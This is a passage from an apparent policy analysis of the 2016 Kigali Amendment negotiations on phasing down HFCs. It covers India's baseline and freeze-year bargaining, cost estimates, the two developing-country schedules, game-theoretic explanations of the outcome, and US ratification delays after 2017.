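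Several developing countries had no system for recording their use of HFCs, which gave them a practical reason to prefer baselines set from future years. The United States replied that the parties had calculated baselines from historical data before. The delegates ran out of time and agreed to continue in Kigali.

### What each proposal would have achieved

Before leaving Vienna, the parties asked the Protocol's technical panel to estimate the climate benefit of each proposal and its cost to the Fund (UNEP's *Decision Ex.III/1*). The panel presented its estimates in Kigali on October 10. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) gives the estimates up to 2050 for developing countries' schedules. The last column below is the cost divided by the emissions avoided.

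| Proposal | Emissions avoided (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Cost to the Fund | Cost per tonne avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American | 75,850 | $3.4–5.3 billion | 5–7 cents |
| Island states | 74,890 | $4.6–7.0 billion | 6–9 cents |
| European Union | 53,260 | $5.6–8.5 billion | 10–16 cents |
| India | 26,130 | $9.3–14.2 billion | 36–54 cents |

India's plan would have avoided about a third as much as the North American one and cost the Fund nearly three times as much, because a growing industry that keeps building plants for HFCs has more of them to convert later. The proposals hardly differed on what developed countries should do, and estimates of the amount avoided there ranged only from 10.0 to 12.5 billion tonnes.

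The comparison was unfair to India in one respect. India had left the steps between the freeze and 2050 for later negotiation, and the panel assumed there would be none. UNEP's *Report of the Twenty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) records that a delegate, apparently Canada's, called this assumption "perhaps unrealistic" and said that India's proposal would do more for the climate than the panel had estimated. The European Union made the same complaint about how the panel had treated the EU's plan.

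The panel may also have judged late baselines too favorably, because it had not considered that a country could produce more HFCs to raise its own baseline. This is the obvious weakness of any baseline set in the future.

According to UNEP's report, the panel's cost figures covered converting factories, compensating closed plants and servicing equipment. But they included only what the Fund would pay. In The Hindu, Arunabha Ghosh and Vaibhav Chaturvedi of the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), a Delhi think tank, estimated that a phase-down would cost the whole Indian economy €12 billion between 2015 and 2050 under India's own proposal and €34 billion under the North American one.

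The delay therefore made the phase-down much more expensive for donors but about two-thirds cheaper for India. The two sets of estimates come from different models, and CEEW's totals are undiscounted, but the figures help explain why each side could believe its own schedule was cheaper.

### The New York declaration

On September 22, Secretary of State John Kerry hosted an event in New York at which more than 100 countries called for an amendment with an "early freeze date" for developing countries. The White House's *Leaders from 100+ Countries Call for Ambitious Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2016) lists among them all 54 African states, the European Union's members, Chile, Colombia and Argentina, which had opposed even a contact group three years earlier. It does not list China, India or Brazil. The countries did not specify a year for the freeze, though Times of India's *In Rwanda,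 India to seek just deal on phasing out of HFCs* (2016) reported six days later that rich countries wanted 2021.

Sixteen donor governments also offered the Multilateral Fund $27 million for 2017, beyond their normal contributions, if the parties adopted an ambitious amendment in 2016 with a sufficiently early freeze. Nineteen philanthropists and foundations, including Bill Gates and the Hewlett Foundation, announced $53 million to make cooling in developing countries more energy-efficient. The White House did not mention a freeze date as a condition for that money.

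The donors' $27 million was less than 1 percent of even the panel's lowest estimate for the North American proposal, so a share of it is unlikely to have persuaded any large country to change its freeze year. It was more useful as a sign that donors would pay for action on HFCs without taking the money from other work. Ghosh and Chaturvedi welcomed the philanthropists' money but expected the transition to cost far more.

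The United States also published new test results that day from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had found that several replacement refrigerants worked as well as the usual ones in rooftop air conditioners at high temperatures. Experts from India, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia were on the panel that guided the tests. The results weakened the argument that substitutes fail in the heat, at least for rooftop units. Ghosh and Chaturvedi wrote that India still needed more tests in its own conditions before it could firmly commit.

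### India's offer

When the talks resumed in Kigali on October 8, India offered a trade. According to Down To Earth, India would consider moving its baseline from 2028–2030 to 2024–2026, bringing its freeze forward accordingly, and making a 10 percent cut by 2032. In return, developed countries would have to cut their use by 70 percent by 2027, three years sooner than they had proposed, and provide more money and technology.

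The demand about 2027 was meant to bring down the price of HFC substitutes before India had to buy them. If developed countries gave up most of their HFCs first, manufacturers would by then be making the substitutes in large quantities. The magazine also argued that developed countries' proposed cuts hardly went beyond what they would have done anyway.

India also wanted China to have a separate, earlier schedule, with good reason. A 2014 industry study cited by Down To Earth put annual HFC use at about 470 grams per person in developed countries, 117 in China and 17 in India. China accounted for 60 percent of the world's HFC production and a quarter of its consumption, while India had less than 3 percent of each. CEEW expected HFC use to grow quickly from 2015 in China, but only after 2025 in India. A common baseline around 2020 would therefore have included much of China's growth and very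 little of India's.

Reports differ on what India originally asked for. NRDC and the Shakti Foundation, an Indian clean-energy group, give a baseline of 2028–2030 and a freeze in 2031. Those are the figures in India's written proposal, which it presented again in Vienna. The newspaper Business Standard, in an article republished by The Wire (2016), gives a baseline of 2027–2028 and a freeze in 2030. It also says India demanded the 70 percent cut by 2025.

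The two freeze years, 2031 and 2030, probably come from different stages of the talks. Down To Earth's *Countries close to agreeing on a dual baseline for HFC phase down* reports that India wanted a six-year gap between its baseline and its freeze. Six years after 2024, the first year of the revised baseline, is 2030. This suggests that India first sought a 2031 freeze, then sought 2030 after it moved its baseline.

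The remaining differences are harder to explain. No other account mentions a 2027–2028 baseline, which may have been a short-lived bargaining position or a mistake. Several Down To Earth articles give 2027 as the date for the developed countries' 70 percent cut, so that date is better supported than 2025.

### What the baseline years were worth

To see how much India was offering to give up, suppose a country uses 100 units of HFCs in 2021 and its use grows by 10 percent a year. The example leaves out the baseline's HCFC component.

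| Baseline years | Use in each year | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 91, 100, 110 | about 100 |
| 2024–2026 | 133, 146, 161 | about 147 |
| 2028–2030 | 195, 214, 236 | about 215 |

India would lower its baseline by about a third if it moved its baseline years from 2028–2030 to 2024–2026. Moving them further, to China's years of 2020–2022, would lower it by another third.

A freeze would also require this country to cut its use, not just hold it steady. If nothing changed, its use would reach 195 units by 2028, but a 2024–2026 baseline would limit it to 147, roughly its level in 2025.

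The HCFC component makes this easier. *Implications of different baselines and freeze years for an operational strategy* (Chaturvedi and Sridhar, 2016), presented at a side event in Kigali on October 12, gives CEEW's projections for India. With an HCFC allowance close to the one the parties later adopted, India's baseline would be 77 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2020–2022 and 106 million for 2024–2026. With a smaller allowance, it would be 135 million for 2028–2030. India's offer to move from 2028–2030 to 2024–2026 therefore lowered its baseline by about 29 million tonnes a year, and its refusal to join China's group, which used 2020–2022, kept the baseline about 29 million tonnes higher than it would otherwise have been.

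In these projections, India's use would not exceed the 2024–2026 baseline until 2028, the year of the freeze. One large industry, probably commercial air conditioning, would then have to switch to other refrigerants immediately, and two more would have to follow by 2038. These dates depend heavily on growth. If India's use of refrigerants grew by less than 6 percent a year after 2020, the first industry could wait until 2033, even with moderate cuts before then.

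### Kigali, October 10 to 15

On Tuesday, October 11, Kuwait proposed two baselines on behalf of the developing countries, 2020–2022 and 2024–2026. China's delegate explained that developing countries held very different positions and that each could choose the years that suited it. This was a large step towards agreement, since Earth Negotiations Bulletin had counted six proposed groups at the Vienna talks.

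Developed countries were wary. The European Union was willing to consider two baselines but wanted more information, and Canada complained that it was hard to negotiate without knowing which countries would choose which years. Brazil replied that developing countries could not name freeze years yet because they were still negotiating them among themselves. Down To Earth's later accounts describe firmer opposition from developed countries, led by the United States, that lasted until the end of the week.

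Ministers joined the talks on Thursday. India announced the same day that its manufacturers would have to destroy their HFC-23, without payment from the Multilateral Fund. But the contact group adjourned that night without discussing some of the critical issues, and many delegates lost hope. "We went to the brink, where we thought it would not happen," one of them told the Bulletin.

The deadlock ended on Friday. Kerry met India's environment minister, Anil Madhav Dave, twice that day, according to Scroll and NDTV. Dialogue Earth reports that the United States accepted two schedules for developing countries only after these talks. In exchange, India accepted a freeze in 2028. Developed countries also moved their 70 percent cut from 2030 to 2029.

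Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a broader effort, with several high-level bilateral meetings on Friday morning and an informal group that put together the final package that evening. It does not name the participants. The accounts are compatible if Kerry and Dave settled the dispute over India's dates and other delegates fitted the result into a package everyone could accept.

The presence of more than 40 ministers helped, because negotiators could no longer stall by saying they had to consult their capitals. Dave apparently made full use of his freedom. India's cabinet approved its delegation's position only after the meeting, according to a government release of November 30 reprinted by Indian Employees as *Cabinet approves the negotiating position adopted by the Government at the Meeting* (2016). Indonesia's delegate, by contrast, had come with a mandate for a freeze in 2025, which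 his government had worked out with industry. He said he would not block an earlier date but wanted his objection in the meeting's report.

Other developing countries also compromised so that there would be only two groups. Thailand and Cambodia, like Indonesia, preferred 2025 to 2024. The African countries, the island states and a group of Latin American countries had wanted to start sooner.

The contact group finished on Friday evening, and delegates had a few hours to read the text before the full session resumed at 1 am. Russia, Belarus and three Central Asian states had already obtained a slightly easier schedule than other developed countries. Russia now proposed making contributions to the Fund for HFC work voluntary. The European Union answered that many countries had agreed to an amendment only on condition that they received the money, and Russia settled for a statement in the meeting's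 report.

The parties adopted the amendment at 6:54 am on Saturday, October 15. UNEP's draft note for the tenth anniversary gives 7:45 as the time of the applause. The times may differ because the ministerial session had to adopt the text formally after delegates finished going through it.

### The two schedules

The parties put most developing countries in Group 1. Group 2 consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The percentages below are cuts from each country's baseline.

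| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline years | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10 percent in 2029 | 10 percent in 2032 |
| Second cut | 30 percent in 2035 | 20 percent in 2037 |
| Third cut | 50 percent in 2040 | 30 percent in 2042 |
| Final cut | 80 percent in 2045 | 85 percent in 2047 |

Group 2's final cut is larger as a percentage, but it applies to a later and usually higher baseline. The example country above would end with 20 units under Group 1's terms and 22 under Group 2's. The difference is larger in the years just before Group 2's final cut. Group 2 countries may still use 70 percent of their baseline in 2046, and must then fall to 15 percent in a single step. In 2045 and 2046, the example country could use 103 units in Group 2 but only 20 in Group 1.

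The next table compares these results with what each side wanted. The opening positions are mostly the ones the Shakti Foundation recorded for July, but India's also includes its October offer.

| Side | Opening position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, European Union and other developed countries | Developing countries: baseline 2017–2019, freeze 2021. Own 70 percent cut by 2030 | Two groups, with freezes in 2024 and 2028. Own 70 percent cut by 2029 |
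| China | Baseline within 2019–2025, freeze 2025 or 2026 | Baseline 2020–2022, freeze 2024 |
| Latin American group and Pacific islands | Baseline 2017–2019, freeze 2021 | Baseline 2020–2022, freeze 2024 |
| India | Baseline 2028–2030, freeze 2031. In October, baseline 2024–2026 and a freeze probably in 2030, if developed countries cut 70 percent by 2027 | Baseline 2024–2026, freeze 2028, with a technology review and a possible two-year deferral |
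| Gulf states | Baseline 2024–2026, freeze 2028 | As proposed, with the same review and possible deferral |
| Iran | Baseline 2024–2027, freeze 2029 | Same terms as India |
| Pakistan | Baseline within 2019–2025, freeze 2025 or 2026 | Same terms as India |

The Gulf states got exactly the dates they had asked for in July, and Pakistan got later dates than it had requested. India moved to the Gulf states' dates from a much later position, although Indian commentators usually describe Group 2's terms as the product of Indian diplomacy. India's size and Modi's promise in June probably made the United States more willing to accept a second group, which also benefited the Gulf states and Pakistan.

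### The review and the possible deferral

Group 2 also obtained a way to ask for more time. In UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/2*, adopted with the amendment, the parties asked the technical panel to review substitutes for HFCs in 2022 and every five years after that. They also asked for a separate review four or five years before 2028, which they would use to consider letting Group 2 countries comply two years late if growth in the relevant industries exceeded "a certain threshold".

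According to Scroll, India's lead negotiator, Manoj Kumar Singh, said after the deal that India would try to move its freeze to 2030 if a review in 2022 found no suitable alternatives. A two-year deferral would give India the freeze year it had probably wanted. But Singh seems to have treated the two reviews as one, and the parties had not promised a deferral or defined the threshold for granting one.

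The panel published a technical review of alternatives in 2024. The parties responded in UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/10* by asking for more information on substitutes for Group 2 countries in the panel's 2026 assessment, to help those countries "prepare for" the freeze. The parties did not mention a deferral, and UNEP's anniversary note of July 2026 still gives 2028 as the freeze year.

India did not get the exemption for very hot countries. The exemption covers certain types of air conditioner in 34 listed countries where the average monthly peak temperature exceeds 35°C for at least two months a year. India is the only member of Group 2 not on the list. India based its case for later dates at least as much on its low use of HFCs, its expected growth and the price of patented substitutes as on heat, although UNEP's note describes Group 2 as countries with high temperatures.

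### The money

India had asked the Multilateral Fund to pay the full cost of conversion. The parties kept the old formula of agreed incremental costs, but listed many of the items India wanted. *Decision XXVIII/2* allowed the Fund to cover lost profits and compensation for workers when a factory making HFCs closes or reduces production. The Fund could also pay for patents and royalties, but for companies that use HFCs, these costs had to be "necessary and cost-effective".

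The parties also agreed that factories built after a cut-off date would not qualify for conversion money. The date is January 1, 2020, for Group 1 and January 1, 2024, for Group 2. This partly addresses the campaigners' complaint that India's 2015 proposal would have rewarded companies for building HFC plants, but Indian companies still had more than seven years after Kigali to build plants that could qualify.

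Developed countries promised "sufficient additional financial resources" without naming a sum. The Fund's executive committee had two years to draft the detailed rules, including the period for which the Fund would cover higher operating costs. So when the parties adopted the amendment, nobody knew how much of its costs India would recover.

### Coup, compromise or concession

Chandra Bhushan of the Centre for Science and Environment gave the most favorable Indian verdict, in an article reprinted by KSG India as *India's coup at Kigali*. He argued that India had won by offering to do more if developed countries did more, whereas in climate talks it had usually demanded action from them and offered nothing. Down To Earth's *A win-win deal* similarly called the amendment a "huge success for India". Bhushan estimated that the agreement would avoid about 70 billion tonnes of emissions, twice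 as much as India's original proposal. That fits the panel's total of 36 billion tonnes for the original proposal, although the panel's figure was probably too low.

Bhushan is persuasive about the trade but less so about HFC-23. In Down To Earth, he calls India's order of October 13 a "moral victory" that pressured the United States and China to act on the gas. By his own figures, the order would avoid 100 million tonnes over 15 years, about one seven-hundredth of what he expects from the whole agreement. The United States also did not need India to persuade it, because it had included controls on HFC-23 in its proposals for years.

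Business Standard thought India had conceded a lot. In its account, India came to Kigali after losing ground for several years. It had lost allies because other developing countries found its position unpredictable, and it had less room to bargain because it had an understanding with the United States that there would be a deal in 2016. India then failed to get a freeze in 2030 or full payment of its costs, and developed countries brought their 70 percent cut forward by only one year. An unnamed Indian official told the newspaper that many patents on expensive substitutes would expire by 2028. Two more years would have let Indian companies look for cheaper options before the patented technologies became established.

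Bhushan used the same patents to argue the opposite. He wrote that they would expire in India between 2026 and 2028, and that India had chosen its baseline with this in mind. The schedule supports him, since India's first cut comes in 2032, several years after the patents expire. But if CEEW's projections are right, one large industry would have to switch as soon as the freeze began, so the official's complaint was reasonable for that industry.

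Ghosh and Chaturvedi called the amendment a "good compromise" because it met no country's demands in full. They thought India's main gain was joining a multilateral climate agreement while securing separate terms for itself. Modi called the amendment "fair, equitable and ambitious", as quoted in IndiaSpend's *India's New Hydrofluorocarbon Target = Eliminating 1/6th of India’s Coal-Powered CO2 Emissions*.

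The outcome seems best described as a compromise that favored India. India brought its freeze forward by three years from its written proposal, while developed countries accepted a date for India seven years later than the one they wanted. That comparison makes India's result look somewhat better than it was, because India's opening dates were late enough to leave it room to move. But CEEW's projections also show a substantial gain for India, whose baseline is more than a third higher than it would have been in China's group. Calling the result a concession by India depends mostly on comparing it with an opening position that almost no other government supported.

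The later schedule also allowed more HFC emissions. In *Historic global deal to cut super-pollutant HFC gases*, the Environmental Investigation Agency welcomed the amendment but complained that it left "billions of tonnes of emissions" untouched. India's share of those emissions was probably modest. Ghosh and Chaturvedi expected India to produce 7 percent of the world's HFC emissions in 2050 without controls, compared with 31 percent for China, which had accepted a freeze starting in 2024.

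## How much of the outcome the leaders' deals explain

One could make three claims about how the US–China agreement at Sunnylands affected the Kigali Amendment. The strongest is that it made an amendment inevitable. Another is that there would have been no amendment without it. The weakest is that it only sped up an amendment that was coming anyway.

### The delay after Sunnylands

The dates show that the leaders' deals were not enough on their own to produce the amendment. The parties took 29 months after Sunnylands to agree on the Dubai pathway and another 11 to adopt the amendment. Four months after the summit, China still opposed a contact group. By April 2015 China was ready to negotiate, but four other countries could still stop a group from forming. In Dubai one country held out for about 15 hours. IISD reported that many delegates left worried that a single government could use the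 habit of consensus to "squeeze out additional concessions".

During those months governments also settled matters that Obama and Xi had left open. India wrote its own proposal, the Gulf states won recognition of an exemption for hot countries, and donors made promises about the Multilateral Fund.

The Sunnylands deal affected India indirectly. *Growing apart* (Yang 2023), which draws on interviews and on observation of the Protocol's meetings from 2017 to 2019, reports that China had supported roughly half of India's statements at the ozone talks since 2009 but none in Bangkok in October 2013. One meeting is a small sample, and both countries still opposed a contact group there. But Indians involved in the talks noticed the change, and Yang's interviews suggest that they felt betrayed and began to fear that India would fall behind in markets, technology and funding.

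Even so, Yang finds no real change in India's policy until after Modi's election and a second round of bilateral bargaining in 2014.

### Whether China could have held out

An effective amendment needed the agreement of China, by far the largest producer of HFCs. But this doesn't show that the Sunnylands deal was necessary, because China might have agreed for another reason, most likely pressure from its export markets.

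China was the largest exporter of cooling equipment, with about a third of world exports of air conditioners and 23 percent of refrigerators. According to Yang, ownership of these appliances had leveled off in Chinese cities by 2008 and in the countryside by 2012, so manufacturers turned to buyers in richer countries. Those countries were beginning to restrict HFCs. In 2011, for example, the European Union barred HFC-134a from air conditioners in new car models.

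Chinese chemical companies responded before their government did. In 2010 Changshu 3F Zhonghao announced a plant to make HFO-1234yf for DuPont. That gas replaces HFC-134a and warms the climate very little. In 2012 Juhua and Sinochem Lantian each announced a venture with Honeywell. Yang is only partly right to count these as moves towards gases with less effect on the climate. The Sinochem venture was to make a better foaming agent, but it was to start with HFC-245fa, which has a global warming potential of 1,030.

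The pressure grew after Sunnylands. In April 2014 the European Union adopted a regulation that cuts the HFCs sold there by about four-fifths by 2030. From 2017 the limit also covered the HFCs inside imported air conditioners. The regulation was adopted ten months after Sunnylands, so its adoption can't explain what Xi agreed to there, although the European Commission had proposed it in 2012 and Chinese exporters could anticipate it.

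Still, export rules alone would not have forced China to accept limits at home. A manufacturer can fill the air conditioners it sells in Europe with one refrigerant and those it sells in China with another. Export markets made a phase-down cheaper for China and gave some companies a reason to want one. But the government could have let those companies adapt while it kept objecting in the ozone talks.

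The terms China accepted also went beyond what its industry wanted. Yang compared them with reports by Chinese research institutes and trade associations. China agreed to a freeze in 2024, but three industries that accounted for 71 percent of HFCs by volume preferred one between 2027 and 2029, or at least after 2024.

The best evidence that Sunnylands made China willing to negotiate sooner comes from a Chinese scientist who worked on the country's ozone policy. The scientist told Yang that experts had expected HFC controls, but "we did not know it came so soon and in such radical form." But early in 2013 the National Development and Reform Commission was already planning a cap on greenhouse gases for the five-year period starting in 2016. A reasonable guess is that without Sunnylands, China would have become willing to negotiate a few years later.

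That makes it doubtful that the leaders' deals were necessary, but a delay of a few years could have mattered a great deal. Obama left office in January 2017, three months after Kigali. If China had moved in 2016 instead of 2013, the next American administration would have had to finish the negotiation.

### The companies with substitutes to sell

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies largely determined what governments could do about ozone, because controls could work only if someone developed and sold substitutes. Several of the largest companies wanted limits on HFCs. *Chemical Companies on Board with International Coolant Limits*, a trade press article, notes that the chemical industry fought limits on CFCs in the 1980s, but that Honeywell and DuPont were among the main supporters of restricting HFCs. It suggests they wanted to sell their own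 alternatives, escape cheap competition from HFCs, or both.

Daikin had a different product to promote, air conditioners that use HFC-32. It developed them in 2010, offered other companies free use of some of its patents, and announced in February 2013 that it would sell the air conditioners in India.

These companies made it easier for the United States to propose limits in 2009 and for the parties to believe that limits were practical. Their role explains the timing less well, since some of the main substitutes were available for years while China and India refused to negotiate.

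India's HFC producers sold mainly at home, where they expected demand to grow by 10 to 12 percent a year. According to Yang, the largest of them, SRF, tripled its HFC capacity in 2014. Another producer, Navin, did not agree to make HFO-1234yf for Honeywell until March 2016, and SRF announced its own pilot project a month later. By then, India had proposed an amendment. Unlike in China, where companies had started to adapt before the government changed its position, the Indian government moved first. That suggests diplomacy had an effect of its own, at least on India.

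### Hot climates, the Fund and Paris

The promise of an exemption influenced the Gulf states more than test results did. The parties agreed on the exemption in principle in April 2016, five months before the United States published the Oak Ridge laboratory's results for rooftop air conditioners. Those results came too late to explain why the Gulf states had agreed to negotiate, though they may have reassured some delegates in Kigali.

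The Multilateral Fund's record both helped and hurt the negotiations. *Montreal Protocol at 30* (Birmpili, 2018) reports that the fund had provided more than $3.8 billion to developing countries since 1991. It had also begun to pay for alternatives to HFCs. Chinese manufacturers of cooling equipment received $53.5 million from 2011 to 2013, mostly to switch production lines from HCFCs directly to propane, according to Yang. Few other treaties could have offered developing countries a fund this experienced. But many of those countries had complaints about how the fund had treated them, and the parties could not make much progress until donors addressed those complaints in Dubai.

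Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on climate change five weeks after the Dubai pathway, so the agreement cannot have caused the pathway. The upcoming Paris conference may have helped in Dubai, and the agreement probably helped in Kigali. By then it had just received enough ratifications to take effect, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many delegates saw an HFC amendment as a way to show support for it. The agreement also weakened the argument for leaving HFCs to the climate treaties, because it does not require any country to meet a particular limit on HFCs.

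Duncan Brack of Chatham House, a London think tank, weighs most of these causes in an article for Climate Home News. He credits better substitutes, donors' greater willingness to pay and the spread of HFC rules in developed countries, and considers years of American diplomacy with Brazil, China and India "just as important". That seems about right, although he does not try to separate the effect of the leaders' deals from that of ordinary diplomats' work.

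### Smaller states and the treaty's own negotiators

Island states proposed the first amendment, and they and their allies kept the subject on the agenda through four years without negotiations. But their numbers alone achieved little, and the 108 supporters that campaigners counted in 2011 could not get a contact group set up. Their support became more useful after China and India changed their positions, because the few remaining objectors then stood out.

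In Kigali these states gave up the earlier dates they had wanted. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Micronesia then invited governments to sign a declaration in favor of acting early, in some cases from 2021.

Tina Birmpili, who headed the treaty's secretariat at the time, makes the fullest case for crediting the treaty's own negotiators. She says the secretariat organized workshops alongside the formal meetings and hired professional mediators to run them. In the workshops, delegates could explore ideas without defending their countries' positions. They broke the general complaints about HFCs into specific problems and looked for solutions before negotiating the text. Companies from developed and developing countries held parallel talks.

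Birmpili draws eight lessons from the negotiations, and none concerns the leaders' deals. As head of the secretariat, she had an obvious reason to emphasize its methods. But she does explain how the parties managed to settle baselines, exemptions and funding rules within a year of starting formal negotiations. The leaders had agreed on almost none of these details.

### When a few countries are enough

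Political scientists use the idea of a k-group to explain why a few countries might cooperate when most do not. The idea comes from *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), in which the economist Thomas Schelling imagined identical players who each choose whether to restrain themselves. Each player benefits when others restrain themselves, but always does better by not joining them. Schelling defined k as the smallest number of players who would gain by restraining themselves together, even if no one else did.

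Suppose ten countries can each limit HFCs at a cost of 3. Every country that limits them gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1.

| Countries that limit HFCs | Net gain for each of them | Gain for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 7 | No others |

Here k is 4, because three countries only break even. Outsiders do better than members, so each member is tempted to leave. If one of the four left, it would gain 3 instead of 1 if the other three continued, but nothing if they quit too. A group of exactly four can therefore last if each member expects the others to quit when it does.

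Real countries differ from one another. Schelling allows for one kind of difference by letting a player who causes and feels twice the usual effect count as two. In the example, two such countries would form a k-group by themselves.

The United States and China, perhaps with the European Union, could plausibly have formed such a group on HFCs. They were large producers and users, and limits cost little compared with most climate policies. Showing that they would have gained by acting on their own would require an estimate of what each stood to lose from the extra warming.

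At Sunnylands, Obama and Xi agreed to work with other countries towards a phase-down of HFCs, but they set no limits for their own countries. The agreement looks more like an attempt to recruit a larger group than like a small group starting to cooperate on its own.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

Schelling's model treats each player as a single decision-maker, which fits India especially badly. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game on two levels, in which a leader bargains simultaneously with other governments and with people at home, who must accept the result formally or informally. A leader who misjudges the people at home may be unable to keep a promise, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Opposition at home can also help a leader, because other governments may offer more if they believe the leader cannot accept less.

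India in 2013 is an example of the first problem. Singh agreed to a joint statement with Obama, but a month later India opposed a contact group in Bangkok. Yang reports that the environment ministry did not support the statement and that corruption scandals had weakened Singh's government. India's position became more flexible under Modi, who had more control over his ministries.

Domestic politics also shaped India's terms. The refrigeration industry association urged the government to insist on funding for the full cost of conversion and on a late schedule. Research groups argued that a phase-down would be affordable. Industry associations said that HFO-1234yf cost seven or eight times as much as HFC-134a, while the Council on Energy, Environment and Water expected it to cost three times as much in the long run. The dates India accepted fell between those that industry and the research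 groups wanted.

Yang thinks China's political system gave its government more freedom. Chinese trade associations did not estimate what a phase-down would cost, because they knew such figures would not change the decision. But this freedom had limits, since in Hart's account the chemical companies had delayed a policy change for years. China also had a second level of bargaining, mostly among agencies and state companies.

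### The comparison with the Paris Agreement

In *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, the political scientist Manjana Milkoreit uses both theories to explain why governments accepted in Paris in 2015 much the same arrangement they had rejected in Copenhagen in 2009. Under this arrangement, each country chooses its own emissions target, and the others review its progress. Obama wanted such a system because the Senate was unlikely to approve new binding obligations.

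In Copenhagen in 2009, Obama negotiated the outline in private with the leaders of Brazil, South Africa, India and China. The United States and China had therefore already agreed on the main idea, but that was not enough to persuade many other governments, which rejected the outline.

Milkoreit argues that, to win support, Obama then built a k-group around the United States and China, worked out how countries would review one another's pledges, and made American promises more believable by adopting climate policies at home. In November 2014 he and Xi jointly announced national targets, and governments adopted the Paris Agreement 13 months later. Milkoreit concludes that the agreement would not exist without China's support.

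Her account of the politics is persuasive, but she uses the concept of the k-group loosely. She counts countries until their share of global emissions reaches 55 percent, a threshold she borrows from the Kyoto Protocol's rules for entry into force. In 2015 China, the United States, the European Union and India emitted 25, 13, 10 and 7 percent of the total. These shares don't show whether the group's members would gain by acting alone, which is what defines k. She also writes that China, the European Union, India, Russia and Japan could reach the threshold without the United States, but her own figures for them add up to only 50 percent.

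In both the HFC and Paris talks, China moved closer to the United States before most of the other large developing countries had settled their positions. But the parties took 40 months after Sunnylands to agree on the Kigali Amendment, about three times as long as they took to reach the Paris Agreement after the 2014 announcement. The two presidents offered more in 2014 than at Sunnylands, including targets. Paris also left less to negotiate, because India could choose its own target. The Kigali Amendment sets binding limits, so the parties had to agree on India's baseline and freeze year, and each government then had to ratify the result.

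### Whether small groups are legitimate

The k-group idea supports bargaining in small groups because a few governments that cause most of a problem can make real trades, while talks among almost 200 can drag on over the demands of countries that contribute little to it. The main objection is that small groups exclude governments their decisions affect, as happened at Copenhagen. According to Milkoreit, other governments called the accord unfair and ineffective, and they resented having no part in drafting it. The critics included the countries most vulnerable to climate change, which would have to live with whatever the large emitters decided.

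Supporters of small groups can answer that a fair process achieves little if the largest emitters stay out. The Kyoto Protocol had a broad membership, but the United States never ratified it and China had no binding target. Milkoreit finds that it had no significant effect on climate change. Private talks can also make compromise easier, and other governments can still decide later whether to adopt what a small group agrees. In 2010, after they had had time to consider the Copenhagen Accord, governments formally adopted most of it.

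This last answer works best for HFCs. Obama and Xi left the terms to the Protocol's parties. More than 100 of them already wanted action, and the most vulnerable countries had made the first proposal. A small informal group put together the final package in Kigali, but the contact group and the full meeting still had to approve it. Some governments still resented the pressure, as India's complaint about the joint task force showed.

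### India's leverage

India got more from the negotiations than a k-group model would predict for a country with such a small share of the world's HFCs. The United States accepted a second schedule largely to bring India in, even though a group of large countries could have limited HFCs without India and still kept most of the benefit. Milkoreit calculated that Russia and Japan could likewise have taken India's place in the k-group for Paris.

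India's expected growth explains part of this. If India had stayed out, companies might have moved HFC production there, and the ban on trade with non-parties was too far in the future to stop them. Other governments also cared about keeping the Protocol universal.

The Protocol's custom of deciding by consensus probably mattered more. Schelling's players can only refuse to join a group, but this custom let any government, whatever its size, delay everyone else, as the last holdout in Dubai did. The Gulf states and Pakistan had the same power, and they also got the later schedule.

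The other parties could have outvoted India, so it did not quite have a veto. India could then have stayed out of the amendment, but it would have had no claim on the Multilateral Fund for help with HFCs unless it joined later, on terms others had written. That gave India a good reason to accept a freeze in 2028 while it could still bargain over the rest of the package.

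## 2017 to 2026: what happened when governments changed

The evidence on whether the Kigali commitments can outlast the leaders who made them comes mostly from the United States. Xi and Modi still lead China and India, so neither country has had a new leader who could abandon the deal. In the United States, Obama left office without asking the Senate to approve the amendment, and the presidency passed to Donald Trump in 2017, Joe Biden in 2021 and Trump again in 2025.

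### China and India join in 2021

The amendment took effect on January 1, 2019, without the United States, China or India. It needed only 20 ratifications, and UNEP reports that it reached that number more than a year earlier. Canada ratified it in 2017 and Mexico in 2018, according to Rabe (2026), in *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*. That left the United States as the only one of the three governments behind the North American proposal that had not ratified the amendment.

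Xi announced in April 2021 that China would accept the amendment, while John Kerry, by then Biden's climate envoy, was visiting Shanghai. China formally accepted it on June 17, and it took effect for China in mid-September (Inside Climate News, 2021). India's cabinet approved ratification that August, and India ratified on September 27.

China and India may both have been waiting for the United States. Congress had passed a law on HFCs in December 2020, and a week after taking office Biden had promised to seek ratification. But China also had a practical reason to ratify when it did, because its freeze was due in 2024. India had no such deadline but ratified about three months after China, which suggests that China's decision mattered to it. There is no direct evidence of either government's reasons.

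### Why the United States took six years

The first obstacle was a court ruling. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used the Clean Air Act to ban some uses of HFCs, and two companies sued. *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, a timeline of US policy from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, records that a federal appeals court struck down part of the rule on August 8, 2017. The court found that the relevant section of the act did not let EPA make companies replace substances that do not deplete ozone. India had objected to using the Montreal Protocol to limit HFCs for much the same reason.

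The ruling left the United States without a secure legal basis for carrying out the amendment it had promoted for seven years. Ratification also required the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, and Trump did not ask for it. His administration loosened the existing rules instead. In March 2020, for example, EPA dropped its leak-repair requirements for large appliances that use HFCs.

State governments then changed what companies wanted from Washington. According to Rabe, 13 states passed their own HFC laws between 2018 and 2020. Manufacturers that sold nationwide faced different rules in each of these states, which gave Congress a reason to write national rules.

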